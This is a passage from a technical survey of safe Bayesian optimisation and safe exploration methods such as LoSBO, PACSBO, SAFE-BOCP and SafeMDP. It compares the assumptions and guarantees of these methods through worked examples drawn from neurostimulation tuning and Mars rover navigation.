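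The hardware record, however, is weaker evidence than it looks. At the average failure rate in the simulations, a laboratory that ran one search on each of five machines would have an 82% chance of seeing no violation. A published success may also follow earlier trials in which the engineers learned which settings worked. Fiedler and colleagues argue that a method that needs such a tuning phase solves a different problem, because the safety requirement applies from the first test. A clinician cannot run tuning trials first when a bad setting could cause a seizure.

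### LoSBO: safety from a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should depend only on assumptions that a practitioner can judge. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that no measurement error exceeds. After a test at x_t returns the value y_t, the new safe set is

S_t = S_{t−1} together with all x such that y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ h

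The rest of the algorithm is the same as SafeOpt. A GP still determines the expanders and maximisers, and so which safe option to test next, but the algorithm does not use it to decide which options are safe.

The proof takes a few lines. Let g be the function that measures safety. Every seed option is safe by assumption. If the measurement error is at most E, then g(x_t) ≥ y_t − E. Because g can fall by at most L per unit of distance,

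g(x) ≥ g(x_t) − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ h

so every option that the rule adds is safe. The result holds with certainty if L and E are correct, without any failure probability δ. It also holds for any kernel and any β, so the user can adjust both during the search without affecting safety.

In the stimulation example, L is 0.04 per μA and the noise is at most 0.1. A measured comfort of 1.0 at 100 μA certifies every amplitude within (1.0 − 0.1) / 0.04 = 22.5 μA of that setting as safe. From the same measurement and L, SafeOpt with the determinant form certified only amplitudes within 10.5 μA, because its multiplier allows for much more error at the tested setting than the noise can cause.

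Repeating a test can extend the range, because the rule uses each reading separately and the highest one sets the lower bound on comfort. If the true comfort is 1.0 and one reading is 1.08, the clinician knows that comfort is at least 0.98, and the certified distance grows to 24.5 μA.

This also makes the rule sensitive to a noise limit that is too low. Suppose the noise is normal, and so has no hard limit, and the clinician sets E to three standard deviations. Over 100 tests, there is a 13% chance that at least one reading will be too high by more than E. LoSBO can then certify an unsafe setting, and it never removes a setting from the safe set. To reduce this chance to 1%, E must be about 3.7 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a reading of 1.0 then certifies 15.7 μA, which is still further than with the determinant form.

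Noise can also cause false alarms. If a safe setting is just above the threshold, a low reading there will look like a violation and may trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest doubling E. Every newly certified setting then lies above the threshold by at least the original noise limit, so its readings stay above the threshold. In the example, this reduces the certified distance to 20 μA.

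In simulations with 20 tests per run, LoSBO used β = 2 to choose the tests. It had no unsafe runs and failed to start in only 0.018% of cases. Its final result averaged 90.9%, compared with 82.45% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the true norm. A β of 2 is too small for functions of norm 10, but in LoSBO this only makes the search bolder within the safe set. LoSBO also lost less performance than Real-β-SafeOpt when the GP's length scale was too long.

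These results do not show how LoSBO behaves when L is wrong, because the researchers calculated L from the true function. Tokmak and colleagues object that a user knows neither L nor E in advance, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. But users have more information for estimating a slope than for estimating the norm. Stenger and colleagues suggest using a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest physical knowledge of the system.

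Data from the search can show that L or E is too small. If comfort reads 1.0 at 100 μA and 0.2 at 110 μA, the drop of 0.8 exceeds the 0.6 that the assumptions allow, which is 0.4 for the slope plus 0.2 for two measurement errors. The clinician should then stop. If no such contradiction appears, L or E could still be too small at untested amplitudes. Estimating L from the search would require tests that must be safe before L is known.

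LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee that the search will eventually cover the reachable set. That guarantee relies on using narrow GP intervals to certify new options, which LoSBO doesn't do. If β is too small, the upper bound at a useful expander can also fall below the true value, and LoSBO may then drop that option from the expanders and never test it again. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, although they found no such functions in their experiments. A user who sees the search stall can increase β, which is safe in LoSBO.

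### LoSBO without a grid

LoSBO inherits SafeOpt's need for a finite list of options. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB drops the expanders and maximisers and tests the safe option with the highest upper bound, μ + βσ. It doesn't need a list, because LoSBO's safe set has a simple shape. Each test certifies a ball around the tested option with radius

(y_t − E − h) / L

and the safe set is the union of these balls and the seed set. In the stimulation example, the first ball is the interval from 77.5 to 122.5 μA. The algorithm searches each ball from several starting points, which a computer can do in parallel, and takes the best result.

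On functions of one variable, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also tested it on functions of two, six and ten variables, but on these they compared it only with random search. Its safety proof is the same as LoSBO's. It drops the deliberate search for expanders, so it could get stuck in the same way as Safe-UCB.

### Estimating the norm from data

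A second group of repairs keeps the norm but estimates it during the search. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, start from the norm of the GP's predicted mean, which they can compute exactly. It is usually too low, because the mean has only the bends that the data require. As tests accumulate, it rises towards the true norm. PACSBO turns it into an upper estimate as follows:

1. A small neural network predicts the true norm from the norm of the mean and a measure of how densely the tests cover the range. The researchers train it on artificial functions whose norms they know.
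2. The algorithm generates many random functions that fit the data and computes their norms.
3. It checks whether the network's prediction is at least the average of those norms plus a margin w. If not, it generates more random functions and, if necessary, multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

For q random functions, the margin is

w = (largest possible norm − smallest possible norm) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2q))

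w is 0.17 when the norms lie between 0 and 10, there are 5,000 functions, and δ = 0.1. For a function with a true norm of 1, the required estimate fell from 5.71 after five tests to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

The margin covers only the error from averaging a limited number of random functions. The guarantee also assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average over all such functions. If a patient's comfort function is too rough to satisfy this assumption, generating more random functions won't help. The user also determines how large the random norms can be by choosing the number and height of each function's bumps. In effect, the user still guesses B, although the data can now correct that guess.

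In one test with a true norm of 2, the researchers deliberately made both guesses too low. SafeOpt, with B = 0.4, tested unsafe options. PACSBO stayed safe, but the protection came mainly from the neural network. Its guarantee meant little with random functions this smooth. PACSBO also tuned a real Furuta pendulum without a failure, but that test used only 15 samples. The paper proves a bound on the estimated norm but leaves a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work.

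The 2025 successor by Tokmak and colleagues replaces the average with a high percentile. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, discards those with the largest norms (just under 8% of them with the paper's settings) and uses the largest remaining norm as its estimate. A neural network can raise this estimate but not lower it. If the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, the estimate is high enough with probability at least 90%. A separate 1% allowance covers the chance that the 1,000 functions were an unrepresentative sample.

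The paper combines this with the usual bounds to prove that every test is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This is much weaker than the 99% that SafeOpt guarantees when B is known. A user can choose a level above 90%, but this raises the estimate and makes the search more cautious.

The extension to a whole run looks doubtful because the proof keeps the smaller of the old and new estimates at each step. If each of two estimates has a 10% chance of being too low, the smaller one has up to a 20% chance of being too low, and that chance can grow further over the many estimates in a long run.

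The successor also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested options. This helps because a function is often roughest where it is unsafe, and the search never needs to test options there. Suppose a controller multiplies a robot's distance from its target by a at every step. Over 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks to almost nothing if a = 0.9999 but grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. A norm for a small region on the stable side does not have to account for this jump, as a norm for the whole range would. Smaller regions also allow a finer grid in problems with many settings.

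In a simulation with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt ran unsafe tests with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in the available time with B = 25. The new algorithm found the optimum without running unsafe tests. It also improved simulated control policies with up to eight parameters and completed 30 safe iterations on a real Furuta pendulum.

The researchers tested the estimate on 200 generated functions with known norms, and it was too low for only two of them. But they built these functions in much the same way as the random functions behind the estimate, so the test is weak evidence that the estimate works for functions that arise in nature. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to a prior on the unknown function. A better check would use densely measured comfort curves from earlier patients. The clinician could give the algorithm only a few points from each curve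 and see whether its bounds contain the rest.

### Kernels learned from earlier tasks

The user can also learn the kernel from data on earlier patients or machines. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, assume the user has data from several similar systems, such as the same robot under different conditions. Their method, SaMBO, trains neural networks on these data to produce the GP's mean and kernel. The prior mean in the clinician's model might then already reflect that comfort usually falls as current rises, which a zero-mean GP would have to learn again for every patient.

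With few data sets, such a model can easily become overconfident. The training therefore pulls it towards an ordinary GP with a squared exponential kernel, which takes over where there are not enough data. That GP has its own length scale and variance, so the original problem returns in a smaller form. SaMBO chooses these settings with two measures:

- **Calibration** is how reliably the confidence intervals contain the actual values.
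- **Sharpness** is how narrow the intervals are.

Very wide intervals are reliable but useless for finding new safe options. SaMBO therefore looks for settings that give the narrowest reliable intervals. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned models helped existing safe methods find good settings with fewer tests, and Rothfuss and colleagues report no loss of safety.

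Instead of a known kernel, this approach assumes that the earlier functions are representative of the new one, for instance because all of them are random draws from the same process. This assumption may not hold for a patient with an unusual injury. If the earlier data come from safe searches, they also contain few measurements beyond the safety threshold, where comfort may fall most steeply.

Users can check the learned model by leaving out one earlier system at a time, training on the others and testing whether the bounds hold for the one left out. This check is convincing only with many systems. For example, if the bounds held for all of 20 earlier patients, the failure rate for new patients could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 patients without a failure, and extra measurements on the same few patients would not reduce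 that number.

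## Weaker guarantees that need fewer assumptions

The repairs so far are still meant to prevent any violation over the whole run, which requires assumptions that the user may be unable to justify. The user can instead accept a weaker guarantee that holds under weaker assumptions.

### Four guarantees that sound alike

"Safe with high probability" can refer to any of these guarantees:

| Guarantee | Condition | Violations in 100 tests |
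|---|---|---|
| Whole run | P(g(x_t) ≥ h for all t) ≥ 1 − δ | None, except with probability δ |
| Each test | P(g(x_t) ≥ h) ≥ 1 − δ for each t | One on average, for δ = 0.01 |
| Long-run share | Unsafe tests / T ≤ α | Up to ten, for α = 0.1 |
| Budget | Number or total size of violations ≤ B | Whatever B allows |

The first two guarantees are easy to confuse. If each of 100 independent tests has a 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Tests in one run are rarely independent, because they rely on the same model of the same patient. When they aren't independent, the 1% limits only the average number of violations.

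The uniform bounds behind SafeOpt give the much stricter whole-run guarantee. In the stimulation example, 123 μA has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe under the GP, so it meets a per-test safety requirement of 95%. If the clinician instead limits the total risk over 100 tests to 1% and divides it equally, each test is allowed a risk of only 0.01%. The clinician then has to subtract 3.72 standard deviations from the mean, which lowers the bound at 123 μA to −0.76.

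*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) offers a per-test guarantee. Its algorithm accepts an option if μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ h. The paper calls this rule optimistic, but a 99% chance of safety requires β ≤ −2.33, which makes the left side an ordinary lower bound. With a positive β, the rule can accept options that are more likely to be unsafe than safe.

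### Controlling the violation rate

Conformal prediction methods set a model's error bars from the errors it has made on real data, without assuming the model is correct. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) uses an online version, which adjusts the error bars after every test. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, runs SafeOpt with GP bounds but raises the multiplier β after a violation and lowers it after a safe test.

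Suppose first that the clinician can measure comfort exactly. Let v_t be 1 if test t was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. The algorithm keeps a score e_t, the excess violation rate, and updates it by

e_{t+1} = e_t + η(v_t − a)

where η is a step size and a is an internal target rate. The multiplier for the next test is

β_{t+1} = Φ⁻¹((1 + e_{t+1}) / 2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative probability. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1. At a score of 0, β is zero, and the algorithm accepts any setting whose predicted comfort reaches the threshold. At a score of 1, β is infinite, and only the seed settings remain. To keep the share of unsafe tests within α over T tests, the internal target is

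a = (αT − 1 − (1 − e_1)/η) / (T − 1)

With 50 tests, a permitted rate of 10%, η = 2 and a starting score of 0.95, a is 0.081. Each safe test lowers the score by 0.16 and each violation raises it by 1.84. The table shows a run in which the first violation occurs on the seventh test.

| Test | Score e | Multiplier β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.96 | Safe |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.25 | Safe |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.62 | Safe |
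| 7 | −0.02 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 8 to 13 | 1.81 falling to 1.00 | Infinite | Safe, seed settings only |
| 14 | 0.84 | 1.41 | Search resumes |

The proof first bounds the score. A violation can happen only while the score is below 1, so the score never exceeds 1 + η(1 − a). The score also equals e_1 + η × (violations so far − a × tests so far), so bounding it limits the number of violations. The formula for a makes that limit αT, which is five in this example.

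The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the comfort function. It does require that the seed settings be safe and stay safe, and that the clinician notice each violation at once. The proof also requires a to be at least zero, which means αT must exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every α above zero, but if αT is below 1, no violation is permissible, and the first test with a finite β could already be unsafe.

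The guarantee comes from returning to the seed set and depends little on the GP. A clinician who tried currents at random and returned permanently to the seed set after the fifth violation would have the same guarantee. The GP only helps the clinician find a good setting before the permitted violations run out.

The rule can also react slowly. If the first 30 tests are safe, the score falls to −3.9, and it then takes three violations to lift β above zero. Starting the score at 0 would be even riskier. With a zero-mean GP and a threshold of 0, one comfortable reading at 100 μA makes the predicted comfort positive at every amplitude, so the algorithm could go straight to 500 μA.

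If measurements are noisy, a reading can be above the threshold h when the true value is below it. A second version therefore counts every reading below h + ω as unsafe, where ω is large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, no noise value in the run reaches it. This keeps the true share of violations within α with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50 tests, δ = 0.1 and normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, ω is 0.29.

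This version requires a known limit on how often large errors occur, or noise samples to estimate that limit. It also works badly if the seed settings are close to the threshold, because ordinary readings there count as violations and can keep β infinite. The published proof doesn't account for these false alarms, but the proof's conclusion still holds because they only make the algorithm more cautious.

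Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the GP's length scale was three times too long. With a permitted violation rate of 30% over 50 tests, SAFE-BOCP stayed within the limit throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible reward by test 20. SafeOpt's violation rate exceeded 30% for much of the run, and its reward levelled off at 94.5%. In 20-test runs where SafeOpt's assumptions held (the kernel was correct and the norm bound valid), SafeOpt reached about 83% with no violations and SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% with a permitted rate of 10%, so accepting violations gained very little.

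The researchers also tested both algorithms on film recommendations, where nobody knows the true norm. A film counted as unsafe if the user rated it below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt, with B set to 3, recommended some unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films within every limit tested. In a simulated chemical reactor, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt met its own target only when the measurements were noisy enough, because more noise raises its multiplier and makes it more cautious.

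### Noise that is not well behaved

SAFE-BOCP drops the assumptions about the constraint function. The scenario-programming method of Tokmak and colleagues still assumes that the norm is known, but not that the noise is sub-Gaussian and equally large everywhere. A patient's comfort ratings may vary more at strong currents, and an occasional rating may be far off. The method can handle both if the user can generate random noise values that behave like the real ones.

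For each test, a computer draws m noise values, called scenarios, and takes the largest absolute value as a limit ε̄. The real noise should exceed this limit with probability at most ν, and κ is the allowed chance that the draws are too unrepresentative for this to hold. For a single function, m must satisfy (1 − ν)^m ≤ κ, so 66 draws are enough when ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001. To cover all tests, the algorithm divides κ among them, which raises the number of draws to only 158 by the hundredth test.

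The multiplier after t tests is then at most

β = B + √(ε̄_1² + … + ε̄_t²) / √λ

This formula allows for errors that all point in the same direction, so repeating a test does not average out the noise. If the clinician keeps testing 100 μA, the standard deviation there shrinks as 1/√t, but the noise part of β grows at least as fast as √t, so the uncertainty about comfort at 100 μA never falls below about ε̄. Tokmak and colleagues therefore do not prove in general that the search will finish.

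The safety theorem also has a problem. It is meant to guarantee, at confidence 1 − κ, that all tests in the run are safe with probability 1 − ν. The proof limits the noise one test at a time, but the bounds after 20 tests depend on all 20 noise values. The chance that all 20 stay within their limits may be as low as 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Dividing ν by the number of tests would fix this, though it would require more draws, which take little compute, and make the limits somewhat wider.

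In a simulation with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting, the new method stayed safe and the standard bounds led to violations. But the researchers gave the standard bounds a noise level R of 0.00001, although the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.1 at a setting of 0.5, so the violations could be due to the wrong noise level rather than the heavy tails. The new method also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm over 200 tests without a violation.

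### Random curves in place of a norm

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* extends this sampling approach from the noise to the unknown function, so the user no longer needs a norm bound. Instead, the user supplies a probability model that can generate whole curves. The model can include sudden jumps, such as pain that starts abruptly when the current reaches another nerve. A squared exponential kernel rules such jumps out. After each test, the computer

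1. draws a random curve from the model and a random error for each measurement;
2. changes the curve's coefficients as little as possible so that it passes through the measurements minus those errors;
3. repeats this many times and takes the lowest and highest curve at each setting as the bounds.

Here, ν is the maximum probability that the patient's comfort curve leaves the bounds anywhere, if that curve comes from the same distribution as the adjusted curves. κ is the maximum probability that the computer happens to draw an unrepresentative batch of curves and so makes the bounds too narrow. The experiments used ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, so each test may be unsafe with a probability of up to about 10.1%, almost all of it from ν.

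Reducing κ takes only a few more curves. Reducing ν takes many more, and the bounds widen because a larger batch contains more extreme curves. For 1,000 settings, the standard theorem requires 21,338 curves because it treats the upper and lower bound at each setting as separate unknowns, 2,000 in total. In the paper's example, only 41 of those curves touched the bounds anywhere. A newer theorem lets the user draw a batch, count the curves that touch the bounds, and stop if there are few enough. With this theorem, 674 curves were enough, and the bounds were narrower over most of the range.

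The safety theorem covers one test at a time. To limit the risk over 20 tests to about 10%, the user would have to set ν to 0.005. The researchers used ν = 0.1 to tune two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, and no violation occurred in 20 tests.

The weakest point is the assumption that, given the data, the real function has the same distribution as the adjusted curves. The adjustment in step 2 does not generally produce the Bayesian posterior, so the theorem might not apply even if the patient's curve came from the user's original model. The paper presents this assumption as a modelling choice and leaves the effect of a wrong model to future work.

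### Spending a budget of failures

For a run of fixed length, a permitted share of failures is the same as a budget, since 10% of 50 tests is five failures. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* starts from the budget and needs no seed set. Its algorithm, XsF, adjusts the probability of safety that it requires, which began at 10% in the experiments. Each failure raises this probability towards 99%, by a larger step when few failures remain, and a run of safe tests gradually lowers it towards 1%.

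With ten failures allowed in 100 tests, a failure at the first test raises the required probability of safety from 10% to 18%. A failure that leaves only one more in the budget would raise it from 10% to 99%. When the requirement is 50% or less, XsF multiplies the value of a test by the probability that it is safe, as constrained Bayesian optimisation does. Above 50%, it considers only tests that meet the requirement.

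After using up its budget, XsF continues with a 99% safety requirement for each test, so it can exceed the budget. SAFE-BOCP would return to the seed set instead. On a test function of six variables with a budget of ten unsafe tests, XsF averaged 90 safe tests, compared with 68 and 61 for two methods that ignored the remaining budget. It also ended closer to the optimum. With ten variables, it averaged 28 safe tests. A run that completes 100 tests within this budget has at least 90 safe ones, so most of the ten-variable runs must have stopped early or exceeded the budget.

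Xu and colleagues set a budget for the total size of the violations. In their simulated cooling system, each violation counts as the square of the excess temperature, so a budget of 10 allows ten violations of one degree or a single violation of just over three. With this budget, their method cut power use by about 9% in 20 tests and improved much faster than safe Bayesian optimisation. An ordinary constrained method exceeded the same budget more than tenfold.

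Doubling the budget to 20 brought little extra benefit. Even with a budget of zero, the method found good settings faster than safe Bayesian optimisation, so some of the gain must come from how it chooses tests. It expands the safe set only where this might improve the result. The probability of staying within budget comes from the GP, so a wrong kernel can invalidate this guarantee too.

A looser limit lets total violation grow with the number of tests, T. *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation* (2024) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, total violation grows no faster than √(T ln T · γ), where γ is the information gain. For smooth functions, the average violation per test goes to zero, but the total has no fixed ceiling. That may be good enough for tests in a simulator, where a violation only wastes computing time.

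### When nobody can observe the constraint

All these methods assume that a test shows, at least roughly, whether it was safe, but this is not always possible. For example, a clinical trial may require that a new treatment is not much worse for a patient than the standard one would have been, but researchers can't observe how a patient who received the new treatment would have done on the standard one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) adapts SAFE-BOCP to this case.

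Let Y be the measured outcome, with higher values better, and let w be the tolerated loss. The constraint becomes

Y(new treatment) − U + w ≥ 0

where U is an upper estimate of what the standard treatment would have achieved. To find U, the researchers split data from past patients on the standard treatment into two groups. They use the first to train a model that predicts the outcome, and the second to measure how far outcomes exceed its predictions. U is the prediction for the new patient plus a high quantile of these errors, so that the true outcome exceeds U with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.01 the second group must contain at least 99 patients. With fewer, U is infinite, and only the standard treatment passes.

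An outcome above U can conceal a violation, so the algorithm has to aim for a lower rate than the user permits:

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, α′ is 0.04. If the constraint involves four such estimates, each with ε = 0.01, α′ falls to 0.01. Since SAFE-BOCP requires α′T to exceed 1, the trial would need about 100 patients instead of 25.

The method requires past patients to be comparable with new ones, instead of making assumptions about smoothness. If the new hospital treats older people, the researchers give more weight to older patients in the past data, and the guarantee then depends on the weights being correct. If the patient population changes over time, they give the standard treatment at every other step to keep the data current, which halves the number of tests of new treatments.

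Avery and colleagues state the result as a probability of safety at each step, but their argument shows only that SAFE-BOCP limits the expected share of violations over the run. The risk to a particular patient may be higher than that limit. In experiments with film ratings and a chemical reaction simulator, violations stayed below the permitted rate. Most of the violations that the algorithm flagged were false alarms caused by the cautious estimate U. With a small tolerance w, the algorithm often reverted to the standard option.

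### Which guarantee suits which harm

| Harm | Example | Suitable guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | A seizure, a crash that injures someone | Whole run |
| Falls on a different person at each test | One trial treatment per patient | Each test |
| Repairable at a similar cost each time | A broken drill bit | Budget for the number of failures |
| Temporary and worse for larger violations | An overheated compressor | Budget for their total size |
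| Minor and frequent | A film the user dislikes | Long-run share |

A limit on the violation rate does not protect against an irreversible failure. A trial of 1,000 tests with a permitted rate of 1% can cause ten seizures and still satisfy the guarantee. The user cannot set the rate to zero, because SAFE-BOCP needs to allow at least one violation. The method also learns from violations that its bounds are too narrow. Until the first one occurs, every safe test lowers β and makes the next test riskier. This is a sensible way to find the right level of caution in a film recommender, but in the clinic the first violation may be the seizure that the method was supposed to prevent. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

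For irreversible harm, the clinician therefore still needs assumptions about untested settings, because the data that could replace them would come from the failures the clinician is trying to avoid. It makes sense to choose assumptions an expert can judge, such as LoSBO's limits on slope and noise. The weaker guarantees can still be useful for other harms in the same treatment. For example, the clinician could require a whole-run certificate against seizures, limit mild discomfort to 10% of tests, and choose each current only from those that pass both checks.

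## Safe exploration when actions have lasting effects

In the clinic, testing at 100 μA hardly limits which current the clinician can test next. But each move a Mars rover makes determines where it is and which moves it can make next.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a problem in which actions have lasting effects. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Each step brings a reward, and the learner looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the total reward.

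Lasting effects create a danger that a single test does not have, because an agent can enter a safe state that it cannot leave. For example, a rover may roll down a steep crater wall to a flat, harmless floor and never get out.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, required the agent to have a safe way back with at least a chosen probability. In one of their grid worlds, the agent could move east, but the way back crossed a square of unknown height. One of the five possible heights would block the path, so the move was safe with probability 0.8. The agent stayed away when the required probability was 1, but moved east when it was low enough.

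### SafeMDP and the way back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, built the return condition into SafeOpt. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows exactly where each action leads but not how safe each state is. It fits a GP to noisy measurements of the safety g(s) and certifies states with SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule. The agent may enter a certified state only if

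- it can get there in one move from a state it was already allowed to enter, and
- a path through certified states leads from there back to the states it was already allowed to enter.

Suppose a rover explores four squares, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. It can drive both ways between A and B, between A and C, and between C and D. A ledge separates B from D, so the rover can drop from B to D but cannot climb back. Let L = 1 and h = 0, and count a diagonal as a distance of 2. The seed states are A, with a safety interval of [0.7, 1.9], and B, with [1.2, 1.6].

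| Square | Certified as safe? | Reachable in one move? | Way back | May the rover enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | No, since 0.7 − 1 and 1.2 − 2 are negative | Yes, from A | Directly to A | No |
| D | Yes, since 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | Yes, from B | Only through C | No |

The Lipschitz rule alone would let the rover drop into D. SafeMDP keeps it out and sends it to A, the only expander, for another measurement. If the lower bound at A rises to 1.1, SafeMDP certifies C as safe. The rover can then also enter D, because it can return through C to A. If C is unsafe, the rover would have no safe way out of D, so SafeMDP never sends it there, even though D itself is safe.

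In larger problems, SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest interval and takes the shortest certified path to it. Its theorem closely follows SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and after finitely many measurements it has certified every state that it could safely reach and leave at accuracy ε. The theorem limits the number of measurements but not the number of moves, and the agent may have to travel a long way between measurements.

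### The Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on elevation data for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the researchers set the safety limit at 25°, a rise of about 47 cm per metre. They modelled the unknown heights with a GP. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each strategy ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe move.

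| Strategy | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| SafeMDP without expanders | Made no unsafe move but explored only a small part of the area |
| Safety limit but no return condition | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety limit | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

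The comparison is good evidence for the return condition, since the rover got stranded when it had only the safety limit. It is weaker evidence for the probability guarantee. The researchers replaced the variance multiplier from the proof with a constant of 2, so the bounds extended only 1.41 standard deviations on each side. Even if the GP is right, a move that just passes such a test has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. The researchers also had to tune the GP's settings to get both safety and good exploration on this grid. SafeMDP assumes that every move takes the rover to the intended place, which isn't true if its wheels slip.

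### An unknown reward as well

SafeMDP maps the safe region without looking for anything in it. Wachi, Sui and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, added an unknown reward with a GP of its own. Their method sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain, then solves the planning problem twice. The optimistic plan treats uncertain states as safe, and the pessimistic plan treats them as unsafe. The rover moves to the certified state with the highest

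η · (optimistic value) + (1 − η) · (pessimistic value)

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose going left is worth 6 in the optimistic plan and 5 in the pessimistic one, while going right is worth 10 and 3. With η = 0.5 the scores are 5.5 and 6.5, so the rover goes right, where learning about safety could gain it more. With η = 0.2 they are 5.2 and 4.4, and it goes left. Like GoOSE, the method largely ignores uncertain states that could not improve the reward.

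The researchers ran it on two Mars maps, where the rover earned one point for every step in a region of scientific interest.

| Method | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known in advance | 63 | 458 |

SafeMDP scores badly because it does not optimize for reward. On the second map, the rover lost only 11 points from not knowing which slopes were safe, but 380 from not knowing where the interesting region was. On 100 random grids, the new method earned 77% of what a fully informed rover would have earned, compared with 74% for Moldovan and Abbeel's method. That difference is small relative to the variation between grids.

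Wachi and colleagues offer limited theoretical support. They prove that the computed score approaches the same mixture of the best optimistic and best pessimistic values, but this does not imply that the rover finds the best safe policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) gives a stronger result, proving both safety and near-optimal reward for a method that expands the safe region first, as StageOpt does.

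### Limits on expected total cost

A constrained Markov decision process replaces the limit on each state with a limit on a total. The learner acts in episodes of H steps and pays a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. It looks for the policy π that solves

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b

where V_r and V_c are the expected total reward and cost of an episode and b is the budget. The learner may know neither the reward, nor the cost, nor the transition probabilities. In place of a seed set, it has a baseline policy whose expected cost c0 is below b.

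This setting has no return condition. Each episode starts afresh, so a trap matters only through the cost it adds before the current episode ends.

Most methods for this problem are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, apply the idea to problems with S states and A actions over K episodes. If the learner has tried an action N times in a given state and at a given step of the episode, its estimates are

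reward estimate = average observed reward + α · w

cost estimate = average observed cost + (1 + HS) · w

with w = √(Z/N) and Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ). In the second line, the 1 allows for error in the cost itself. The much larger HS allows for errors in the transition probabilities, since landing in an unexpected state can change the cost of every remaining step. In each episode, the algorithm, OptPess-LP, runs the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within b. Optimism attracts it to actions it has rarely tried, and pessimism rules out policies that might be too costly. At first no policy may pass, so it repeats the baseline until the baseline's own estimated cost falls below the midpoint between c0 and b.

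The best policy often uses the whole budget, so pessimistic cost estimates will exclude it for a long time. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use a mixture argument in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* to show why the search still makes progress. Suppose the budget b is 1, the baseline costs 0.2 and the best policy costs exactly 1. If pessimism adds 0.1 to the baseline's cost and 0.3 to the best policy's, the best policy's estimate is 1.3, which is over budget. But a policy that follows the best one with probability 0.7 and the baseline otherwise has an estimated cost of 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1, so it is allowed. As data accumulate, the best policy's permitted share rises towards 1. If the baseline cost 0.6, that share would start at only 0.5, which is why a baseline close to the budget makes the bounds worse.

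The table gives high-probability regret bounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. All three methods keep the expected cost within the budget in every episode. *DOPE* (2021) is optimistic about the transitions as well as the reward. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents DOPE+, which uses tighter estimates and repairs a step in DOPE's proof.

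| Method | Regret over K episodes |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³ √(S³AK) / (b − c0) |
| DOPE | H³ √(S²AK) / (b − c0) |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 √(S²AK) / (b − c0) |
| Lower limit for any method, even without a constraint | H^1.5 √(SAK) |

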